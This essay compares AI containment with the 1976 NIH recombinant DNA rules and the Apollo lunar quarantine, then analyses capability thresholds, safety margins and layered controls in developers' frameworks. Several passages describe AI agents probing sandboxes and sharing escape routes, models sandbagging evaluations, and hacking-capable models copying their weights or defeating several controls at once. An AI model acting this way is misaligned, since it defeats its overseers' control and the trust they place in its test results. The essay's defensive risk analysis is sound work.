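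Berg and colleagues described four levels of containment. The lowest required little more than lab coats, no eating in the laboratory and careful disinfection. The highest required air locks, showers on leaving and treatment of all outgoing air and waste. They said a few experiments should wait, including any that used DNA from highly dangerous pathogens.

### Sorting experiments by the source of the DNA

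In June 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, issued guidelines that replaced the Asilomar recommendations. An official notice, *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*, describes them as stricter than the recommendations. Maxine Singer, one of the organisers of Asilomar, explains how the guidelines worked in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (1977).

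The guidelines set four levels of physical containment. P1 required only ordinary good microbiology practice. P2 and P3 added special equipment and procedures, including safety cabinets and rooms kept at lower air pressure than the rest of the building so that any leak would draw air in. P4 required an isolated facility designed for maximum containment.

Biological containment meant using hosts and vectors that survive poorly outside the laboratory. The usual host was *E. coli* K12, a laboratory strain that rarely establishes itself in the human gut. K12 with ordinary vectors counted as EK1, the lowest level. For EK2, researchers had to weaken the bacterium or the vector further, for example by making the bacterium sensitive to bile salts. They also had to show in laboratory tests that the vector's genes would survive outside special conditions at a rate no higher than one in 100 million.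 EK3 required further tests in animals, including humans or other primates.

The two kinds of barrier multiply each other's effect. If a culture contains $N$ bacteria, a share $e$ escapes and a share $s$ of those survives, the number surviving outside is

$$N \times e \times s.$$

A dense culture has about a billion bacteria per millilitre, so ten litres hold about $10^{13}$. Suppose an accident lets out one in a million (an invented figure). Ten million bacteria would escape, but at the EK2 survival rate the expected number of survivors would be 0.1. Multiplying the two rates is reasonable here because the two barriers fail for different reasons; a torn glove, for example, doesn't make a weakened bacterium hardier.

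The required containment levels depended mostly on where the foreign DNA came from. The table gives the main rules for putting an unsorted mixture of an organism's DNA fragments into *E. coli* K12.

| Source of the DNA | Required containment |
| --- | --- |
| Primates | P4 with EK2, or P3 with EK3 |
| Other mammals, and birds | P3 with EK2 |
| Cold-blooded vertebrates | P2 with EK2 |
| Plants, and simpler organisms such as yeast | P2 with EK1 |
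| The least hazardous bacteria that exchange genes with *E. coli* in nature | P1 with EK1 |

Sources that produced toxins or caused disease needed stricter conditions. Primates needed the strictest, because their tissue was the most likely to contain viruses that infect people and because their genes might do harm in a human body. Embryonic tissue from some animals needed less containment than adult tissue, since it was less likely to carry viruses. Researchers could also work under looser rules once they knew more about their material. A researcher who had purified a fragment to 99% and shown that it had no harmful genes could lower either kind of containment by one step.

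The committee only had to judge which groups of organisms were more likely to contribute something harmful, and did not need to predict what a particular altered bacterium would do.

The guidelines also barred six classes of experiment:

- using DNA from the more dangerous pathogens or from certain cancer viruses
- deliberately transferring genes for very potent toxins, such as botulinum toxin
- making plant diseases more severe or able to infect more species
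- releasing any organism with recombinant DNA into the environment
- giving microbes resistance to a drug that they don't acquire naturally, if this could make the drug less useful
- growing more than ten litres of a culture known to make a harmful product, unless the committee granted an exception

Singer acknowledges that P4 laboratories and weakened hosts might well have contained the barred experiments. NIH deferred them because the harm would have been too great if containment had failed. Britain drew up its own rules at about the same time and did not specifically prohibit any experiments.

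At first the American guidelines applied only to NIH-funded research, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982). Other federal agencies later adopted them and could enforce them through their grants. Congress considered extending them to private industry but never passed a national law. Many companies still submitted their work for approval voluntarily.

### Relaxing the rules

NIH substantially revised the guidelines in December 1978, then updated them about every three months for the next few years. In one test, NIH scientists put DNA from polyoma, a mouse virus, into *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. By the early 1980s, researchers could do most experiments with *E. coli* K12 under the lowest level of containment.

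Critics argued that the early rules had been needlessly strict. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, had served on Berg's committee but soon regretted supporting the moratorium and dismissed the danger. The rules did restrict research. By January 1977, nobody had submitted an EK3 host for certification, so scientists could do experiments with mixed primate DNA, including human DNA, only in the few P4 laboratories.

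Some reassuring evidence was also available from the start. Singer mentions a test in which people swallowed about a hundred billion particles of a virus often used as a vector, and none were found in their faeces. But this test covered only the vector. Berg and colleagues pointed out that scientists knew even less about whether foreign DNA would help its host and vector survive in nature. The polyoma result, which the critics could later cite, didn't exist when NIH wrote the guidelines.

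Researchers later did far more of this work under looser rules, also without any known outbreak, so the early containment rules probably prevented little or no harm. They were still a sensible choice in 1976, because strict rules delayed some research for a few years, while an escaped pathogen might have been impossible to recall. The Scientist's *Reconsidering Asilomar* reports that people generally regard the conference and its guidelines as a success.

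Sorting experiments into levels also changed what people argued about. *Are null segregants new combinations of heritable material*, an article on gene technology regulation, credits the biologist Sydney Brenner with the idea of graded risk categories. It says disputes sometimes shifted to whether the measures were proportionate, and later to whether they were affordable or convenient.

### A quarantine for the Moon

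NASA's problem was harder in one respect, because nobody had yet brought anything back from another world to examine. Deccan Herald's *Cosmic luck*, a news report on later historical research, says scientists at a 1964 conference on the danger agreed that quarantine was both necessary and futile. They thought people would probably fail to contain a microscopic organism, so the best hope was to slow its spread until scientists developed a countermeasure.

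*Restricted by Whom?*, a NASA presentation (Pugel, 2017), lists the assumptions behind the quarantine. Planners were to assume that the Moon had dangerous microbes that could reproduce. They based containment on the strictest methods then used for infectious diseases on Earth, and sterilisation on what it takes to kill the hardiest known organisms. They also agreed that saving human life would take priority over maintaining the quarantine.

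The astronauts were to spend three weeks in isolation. Their spacecraft and samples would go to the Lunar Receiving Laboratory, a new building in Houston where staff would expose plants and animals to Moon dust. If nothing grew from the samples and no plant or animal fell ill, NASA could release them. Otherwise, a committee from several government agencies would first review the results. But NASA regarded the committee as purely advisory, and six of its eleven members came from NASA.

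The committee designed the safeguards around the bacterium that causes plague, the deadliest pathogen it could find. John Hodge, who led an inspection of the laboratory, suggested testing the building with the bacterium that causes Q fever instead. It is much less deadly, but it spreads through the air, survives harsh conditions and can infect a person with fewer than ten cells. Hodge's choice made more sense because a containment test should use the pathogen that is hardest to contain. NASA's managers objected to testing with any live pathogen just before the first landing, and the committee also advised against it.

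### The breaches

*One Small Step for Man, One Giant Leap for Moon Microbes?*, by the environmental historian Dagomar Degroot (2023), gives the fullest account of what went wrong. According to Degroot, NASA assured policymakers and the public that its safeguards were impermeable. In a rehearsal in March 1969, four months before the Apollo 11 landing, containment failed in every laboratory in the building.

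The biggest gap in containment was on the journey home. The Apollo 11 capsule vented cabin air during its descent to protect the crew from carbon dioxide poisoning, according to *The Apollo moon landing was real, but NASA's quarantine procedure was not*. The astronauts then opened the hatch in the Pacific. Deccan Herald cites a 1965 memo in which a NASA official called preventing contamination a moral obligation, even if it affected the mission's weight, cost or schedule, but four years later NASA accepted the gap and kept to its schedule.

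In Houston, gloves split and steam sterilisers leaked or flooded. Over the following weeks, 24 workers were exposed to lunar material and had to join the quarantine. The emergency plan also had an obvious flaw. Staff would move a seriously ill astronaut from isolation to a hospital, even if a lunar infection had caused the illness.

Degroot concludes that the quarantine "looked like a success only because it was not needed". The National Research Council's *The Quarantine and Certification of Martian Samples* (2002) had already called it a failure, saying that a lethal microbe in the samples would have infected the Earth in two places, the Pacific and Houston.

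The Council blamed the schedule for much of this. NASA spent two years planning the laboratory but included the quarantine only in the second year. Construction took another year, which left two years to hire and train staff before the first samples arrived. President Kennedy's goal of landing on the Moon before 1970 allowed little delay, so the committee accepted what the Council called "halfway measures".

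Many of the scientists also saw little point in Houston's strict rules, because they were sure that the Moon was sterile and knew that the capsule had already been open to the ocean. Many breaches went unreported. The scientists were right about the Moon, but their attitude would have been disastrous if they had been wrong. Safeguards against unlikely dangers often have this problem, because people follow the rules for years without seeing them make any difference.

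NASA eventually relaxed the quarantine as evidence came in. In January 1970, the committee favoured ending it for astronauts while continuing to test and contain the samples. A month later, a National Academy of Sciences board found no reason to stop the quarantine. Then bacteria died after exposure to dust from below the Moon's surface, and NASA kept the quarantine for the next mission. It decided to end the quarantine in 1971, after Apollo 14, when astronauts had brought back about a quarter of the material the Apollo missions would collect.

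For samples from Mars, the Council recommended a simpler laboratory and managers who can't override the quarantine for convenience. In *Protecting Earth From Extraterrestrial Contamination*, Cowing (2026) reports a more radical proposal, which is to build a containment facility on the Moon.

### Choosing, setting and holding

In both cases, people could choose containment without knowing whether there was a hazard. They needed a general idea of what kind of danger to guard against, since a laboratory built to contain microbes might not contain an unfamiliar chemical. But "something that infects living things" is a shorter and broader description than a list of dangerous AI capabilities.

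NIH and NASA also decided how strict containment should be without predicting any particular organism. NIH sorted experiments into rough classes of possible harm, while NASA planned for the worst organisms known on Earth. Both relied on long experience with ordinary diseases. People setting controls on AI have similarly long experience with thieves, but much less with AI models.

The two programmes differed most in whether their controls would have contained a real hazard. The biologists paused the riskiest work until they had rules, and the agencies that adopted those rules could withdraw funding from anyone who broke them. NASA had a launch date to meet, and its quarantine committee could only give advice. A lunar pathogen would probably have escaped. The biologists at least combined good laboratory practice with host organisms that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory, though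 the National Institutes of Health acknowledged that confidence in its guidelines rested mainly on scientists' judgement because there was little data.

AI companies face deadlines too, because of competition. OpenAI and Anthropic have both delayed training for safety reasons, so they don't always put the schedule first. But Degroot sees a tendency to play down unlikely catastrophes in favour of smaller, more likely problems, and according to the article in Deccan Herald, he thinks this also happens in work on AI.

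### Where the comparison with AI fails

A capable AI model can test the barriers that contain it, which bacteria and Moon dust can't do. A microbe may escape through a torn glove, but it doesn't search for the weakest glove or tell other microbes where the hole is. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents looked for ways out of their sandboxes and shared what they found. A model may also get through several barriers with the same skill, so multiplying their failure rates, as in the calculation for weakened bacteria, could make the combination look much safer than it is.

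A good safety record can also be weaker evidence for AI than it was for recombinant DNA. *E. coli* K12 was much the same organism in 1980 as in 1976, so researchers could treat each uneventful year as evidence about the next. AI developers keep replacing their models with more capable ones. If a sandbox has held ten models, there is some reason to expect it to hold the eleventh, but a much weaker one if the eleventh is far better at hacking. Developers who relax a control after a good record, as NIH did, may be relying on evidence about models they no longer use.

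Biologists could also use altered bacteria while keeping them contained. In 1982, American regulators approved human insulin made by bacteria that grow in closed tanks, and patients receive only the purified protein. Geologists could likewise study Moon rocks inside a laboratory. A company that keeps an AI model equally isolated can study it but can't sell much of its work, because customers want it to write software, search the web and act on their behalf.

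Some uses of recombinant DNA required releasing organisms from containment, and these are a closer match for AI. A bacterium meant to protect crops from frost has to live on the crops, but the 1976 guidelines prohibited such releases. The first authorised field trial of such a bacterium took place in 1987.

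## Choosing how strict to be, and combining several controls

In 1976, American biologists could set containment by the source of the DNA because they knew which organisms tend to carry diseases. AI developers have no equally good way to sort models before training. They can still decide how strict a control should be without a full forecast, either by building for the most dangerous model they consider plausible or by using a quantity they can measure in advance, such as compute. Many large developers prefer to start with moderate protection and strengthen it when tests show a dangerous capability.

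### Setting the level in advance

Building for the worst plausible model works best where being stricter takes little extra effort or money. Unplugging a test machine from the network takes the same effort however good the model on it is at hacking, so a developer might as well assume it is extremely good. The approach is much less attractive for guards, staff vetting and shielded buildings, where every increase in protection is expensive.

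Deciding what is "plausible" still takes some forecasting, since somebody has to judge how good a hacker the next model could be. But an upper limit is usually easier to give than a best guess, just as a postal clerk can be sure that a parcel weighs less than 30 kilograms without being able to guess its weight.

A developer who prefers a measurable quantity usually chooses compute. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* combines compute with testing. OpenAI wrote the framework to comply with Californian and European law, so the compute thresholds in those laws help determine which models the framework covers. Test results then help determine which safety measures each model gets.

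A measurement only ranks models, so somebody still has to decide how much protection each value requires. Suppose a developer has tested a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train and found moderate isolation sufficient. It might allow moderate isolation for any run up to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and require an air gap above that. As with a compute cap, it would have to lower that threshold every year to account for more efficient training methods.

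Perplexity doesn't have this problem, at least for pretraining. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, who prefers it to compute for that reason. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes a series of thresholds based on perplexity and other evaluations. Before crossing each one, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient. At the first threshold, the main question would be whether people could still monitor the model.

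Nobody has set the limits yet. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki gave neither a first limit nor a date. The choice of units would also affect who reaches a limit first. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its perplexity per token. A limit on perplexity per token would therefore stop an Anthropic model earlier than an equally capable OpenAI model.

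### Leaving room for error

A developer who waits for test results needs a safety margin, because a model can improve between tests and safeguards take time to install. Let $D$ be the test score at which a model becomes dangerous, $g$ the number of points by which scores rise each month, $w$ the months between tests, $b$ the months needed to put the safeguards in place, and $e$ the number of points by which a test may understate the model. The developer should then act at a score of

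$$T = D - g(w+b) - e.$$

Suppose, using invented figures, that a model becomes dangerous when it solves 60% of a set of hacking tasks, and that scores rise by 5 points a month. The developer tests monthly, needs two months to install its safeguards, and thinks the test may understate the model's ability by 10 points. Scores could rise 15 points during the month between tests and the two months of installation, so the developer should act at 60 − 15 − 10 = 35%.

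If the safeguard takes three years to build, the same formula gives −135%. No test score could give enough warning, so the developer has to start building before there is anything to test. A company that wants an SL5 building is in this position.

Developers have to set some controls, such as data filtering and compute limits, before they have a trained model to test. A developer who finds that a finished model knows too much virology can apply these controls only to the next model.

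### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts nine developers whose policies contain capability thresholds, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is one of the most detailed. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to speed up AI research, and defines two capability levels for each.

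In cybersecurity, a model is at the High level if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. It is at the Critical level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal.

OpenAI must protect a High model against theft during development and add safeguards against misuse before releasing it. A Critical model also needs safeguards against severe harm during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. This addition matters because a model can do damage from inside the company, as the July incident showed.

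To decide whether a model has reached a level, OpenAI runs automated tests and compares the results with scores chosen beforehand. A group of its senior staff, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the results. The group can conclude that the model has or hasn't reached the level, or ask for slower work such as expert attacks on the model or laboratory studies. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the group's recommendations.

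OpenAI sets thresholds only for capabilities that somebody can measure, so a danger that nobody knows how to test for has no threshold, however serious it might be. OpenAI keeps a separate list of dangers that need more research, including a model's ability to undermine its own safeguards.

OpenAI's rule for the highest level has changed. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, from December 2023, allowed further development of a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was "high" or below. The 2025 version requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified good enough safeguards. At the time, OpenAI had no Critical model and hadn't yet specified those safeguards.

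Astra tested this rule sixteen months later. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, announced that after a few days of new test results, the company couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI was already using Astra internally. It paused the activities that didn't meet its stricter security requirements and let the others continue. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, two days before the release began.

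CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that in November OpenAI gave the same Critical rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, and released it to a small group of vetted customers. Models rated Critical have so far faced extra conditions but have still been released.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was also rewriting the framework. Some of the newer rules don't depend on a model reaching a threshold. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before it goes to customers. OpenAI concedes that the structured safety documents it wants for frontier training can't yet be as rigorous as the safety cases used in aviation or nuclear power, partly because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

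### Rules that depend on competitors

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also ties safeguards to capability. It used to include a pledge to pause development if the company's safeguards were inadequate, but Anthropic dropped that pledge in a rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies more on published safety plans and risk reports.

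OpenAI's 2025 framework has a milder exception. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It must first conclude that doing so wouldn't meaningfully increase overall risk, then announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

This makes some sense, because a safeguard on one model achieves less when people can get the same dangerous help from another. But it means a test result alone doesn't determine how strict the control will be. Two companies with the same exception could also take turns relaxing their rules, each citing the other as the reason, although OpenAI's condition that it must remain the more protective company should limit this.

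A company can still be stricter than its policy, as Anthropic was when it restricted Mythos Preview.

### Tests that come late or miss something

The Astra case shows that a test can come too late. OpenAI tightened its controls as soon as it had the results, but it had already been using the model under weaker ones. If Astra had tried to break out in July, or a thief had copied it then, the stricter controls introduced in August would have made no difference.

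OpenAI's framework treats it as a sign of Critical ability in AI research if models improve by a whole generation in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and that pace lasts several months. By the time anyone had measured this, OpenAI would have had the dangerous capability for months. The framework also has an earlier sign, a research agent better than any human scientist, but OpenAI would need a reliable way to recognise one.

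Tests can also make a model look weaker than it is, because somebody may later find a better way to prompt it or connect it to better tools. OpenAI therefore treats the result of one round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do. It partly allows for this by treating a threshold as crossed when it can't rule out that the model has crossed it, even without direct evidence.

A model could also deliberately do badly on tests, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI says it would then look for a testing method that overcomes the problem, or assume a cautious upper limit on the model's real ability. Finding such a method may become harder. Pachocki, whom Davidmanheim quotes, expects models to become better at recognising when people are testing them.

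Developers accept these weaknesses mainly because fixed controls burden harmless models as well as dangerous ones. OpenAI's framework calls for measures that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". In 2025 the company said that none of its models up to then could pose severe biological or cyber risks, even without safeguards. If that was right, isolating all of them as strictly as it later required for Astra would have slowed years of research without preventing any biological or cyber catastrophe.

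### How good an estimate has to be

Whether this argument for waiting is a good one depends on what the control costs. Suppose a control costs $c$ and reduces a possible loss $L$ by a share $f$, and the loss has probability $p$. On average, the control saves $pfL$, so it is worth having if

$$p > \frac{c}{fL}.$$

A control that costs 5 and halves a possible loss of 10,000 (both in millions of dollars, say) is worth having if the chance of the loss is above

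$$\frac{5}{0.5 \times 10{,}000} = 0.1\%.$$

A developer still needs to estimate the probability of the loss, but the estimate can be very rough. Three advisers who put it at 0.5%, 3% and 20% differ by a factor of 40, yet all of them should support the control. If the control cost 500, the probability would have to be above 10% to justify it, and only the third adviser should support it.

| Estimated chance of the loss | Average saving | Worth it at a cost of 5? | Worth it at a cost of 500? |
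| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 25 | Yes | No |
| 3% | 150 | Yes | No |
| 20% | 1,000 | Yes | Yes |

The unpredictability argument is therefore stronger against burdensome controls than against light ones. Someone who opposes a light control has to claim that a serious loss is extremely unlikely, and that confident forecast contradicts the argument's premise that nobody can predict the system.

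A control must also reduce the loss enough to justify its cost. If it reduced the loss by only 5%, the chance of the loss would have to exceed 1% to justify a cost of 5, and a control that cost 500 would merely break even if the loss were certain. For most of the five controls, the effect on the risk of a catastrophe is about as uncertain as the risk itself.

The result also depends on who does the calculation. A company that expects to bear only 5% of the loss would compare the cost with a loss of 500 instead of 10,000. It would want the cheap control only if the chance was above 2%, twenty times the threshold for society as a whole. This is a reason for governments to require some controls that a company wouldn't choose for itself.

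The formula is much less useful when the possible loss is enormous. With a loss of 10 million, even the control that costs 500 is worth having if the chance exceeds 0.01%. Nobody can reliably tell a chance of 0.01% from one of 0.001%, and with a large enough loss the formula would justify almost any precaution, including stopping altogether. People who disagree about such cases mostly disagree about how to treat tiny probabilities, and better tests of the model may not settle that.

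### Protecting every model or only the dangerous ones

The same arithmetic can compare a fixed control with one that waits for a test. Suppose a company trains 100 models, one of which would cause a loss of 10,000 if nothing prevented it. The control halves that loss. The company can apply it to all 100 models, or test them and apply it only where the test finds a danger. If testing is free and raises no false alarms, the average totals are:

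| Policy | Control costs 5 per model | Control costs 500 per model | Loss prevented |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control on every model | 500 | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| Test that finds the dangerous model nine times in ten | 4.5 | 450 | 4,500 |
| Test that finds it half the time | 2.5 | 250 | 2,500 |

With the cheap control and the better test, the two policies are almost equal, since protecting every model costs 495.5 more and prevents 500 more in losses. If the test misses half of the dangerous models, protecting every model is clearly better, since it costs 497.5 more and prevents 2,500 more in losses.

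The result is the opposite for the expensive control, which costs ten times as much as it saves when applied to every model but is worthwhile with even the poor test. Developers therefore have a good argument for waiting for test results before requiring a secure building or a long delay, provided the test can come early enough. The argument is much weaker for a cheap measure such as giving a model fewer passwords. Monitoring falls between the two in cost, and OpenAI's rules of August 2026 reflected this. They required monitoring for all training and testing with tools from the level of its Sol model upwards, and even wider monitoring for Astra.

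### What several controls add up to

Developers can usually combine several controls. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) recommends defence in depth, the use of several layers of protection so that safety doesn't depend on any one of them. The paper takes the principle partly from American nuclear regulation, and engineers in other dangerous industries use it too.

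If three controls each fail one time in ten, and their failures are independent, all three fail together with probability

$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.001,$$

or one time in a thousand. Three fairly poor controls seem to make an excellent one. This depends almost entirely on their being independent, because a single event could defeat all of them. Three burglar alarms on the same power supply are no better than one during a power cut.

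Let $s$ be the chance of a shared cause that defeats every control, and $q$ the chance that each one fails for reasons of its own. With $n$ controls, the chance that all of them fail is

$$P = s + (1-s)\,q^{n}.$$

With $s = 5\%$, $q = 10\%$ and three controls, this comes to 5.1%, about fifty times as high as one in a thousand. Adding a fourth control of the same kind reduces it from 5.10% to 5.01%, while halving the chance of the shared cause reduces it to 2.6%.

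Testing the controls one at a time wouldn't reveal the problem. Each would fail about 14.5% of the time overall, and a developer who assumed the failures were independent would multiply the three rates and expect all three controls to fail together 0.3% of the time. The true rate is about 17 times higher. The developer has to test the same attacker against all three controls together, many times, to discover this. By the formula for clean trials, it takes about 3,000 attempts without a complete failure to support a claim that the complete failure rate is at most one in a thousand.

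### The controls that hacking can defeat together

For AI, the most worrying shared cause of failure is probably a model that is very good at hacking. Most of the computers that enforce a developer's controls run ordinary software, so the same skill can work against several of them.

| Control | What a model skilled at hacking could do |
| --- | --- |
| Data filtering | Nothing to its own past training, but it could find the missing material once it was online |
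| Limit on training compute | Nothing about the compute already used to train it, but it could take over other computers for further training |
| Limits on reach | Break out of a sandbox that relies on software |
| Protection of the weights | Steal passwords and copy its own weights out |
| Staged release | Break into the system that controls who may use it, or get out before any release |

OpenAI anticipated part of this problem in its 2025 framework. It warned that a model able to hack and to work for long periods without direction might get past sandboxing and monitoring. The company would then be unable to track or reduce any other risk. In July 2026, agents with reduced safeguards did get past several barriers.

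Limits on reach, protection of the weights and staged release could therefore all fail together. A data filter and a compute limit are different because they take effect before the model exists. Hacking can't put a paper that the filter removed back into a finished training run. But neither control does much to limit the model's hacking ability, which draws on ordinary programming skill and takes less and less compute to train.

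A filter is more useful as a second barrier against biological weapons. An escaped model is less dangerous at first if it was trained without advanced virology. The two barriers aren't fully independent, though, because the escaped model can look for the missing papers.

People can also cause several controls to fail together. A company in a hurry may shorten its security checks, tests and early release stages in the same month, much as NASA's launch date weakened every part of the lunar quarantine. Using AI to guard AI may create another shared weakness, because a guard trained similarly to the model it watches may have the same blind spots. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models.

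A developer can reduce the danger by choosing controls that fail for different reasons. Suppose it replaces one of the three software barriers in the example with a physical one, such as an air gap, which also fails one time in ten but which hacking can't affect. A 5% chance of a successful hack then defeats only the other two, and the chance that everything fails is

$$0.05 \times 0.1 + 0.95 \times 0.001 \approx 0.6\%,$$

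or about one in 170. The developer still has three controls, and the new one is no more reliable than the one it replaced, but a complete failure is now more than eight times less likely.
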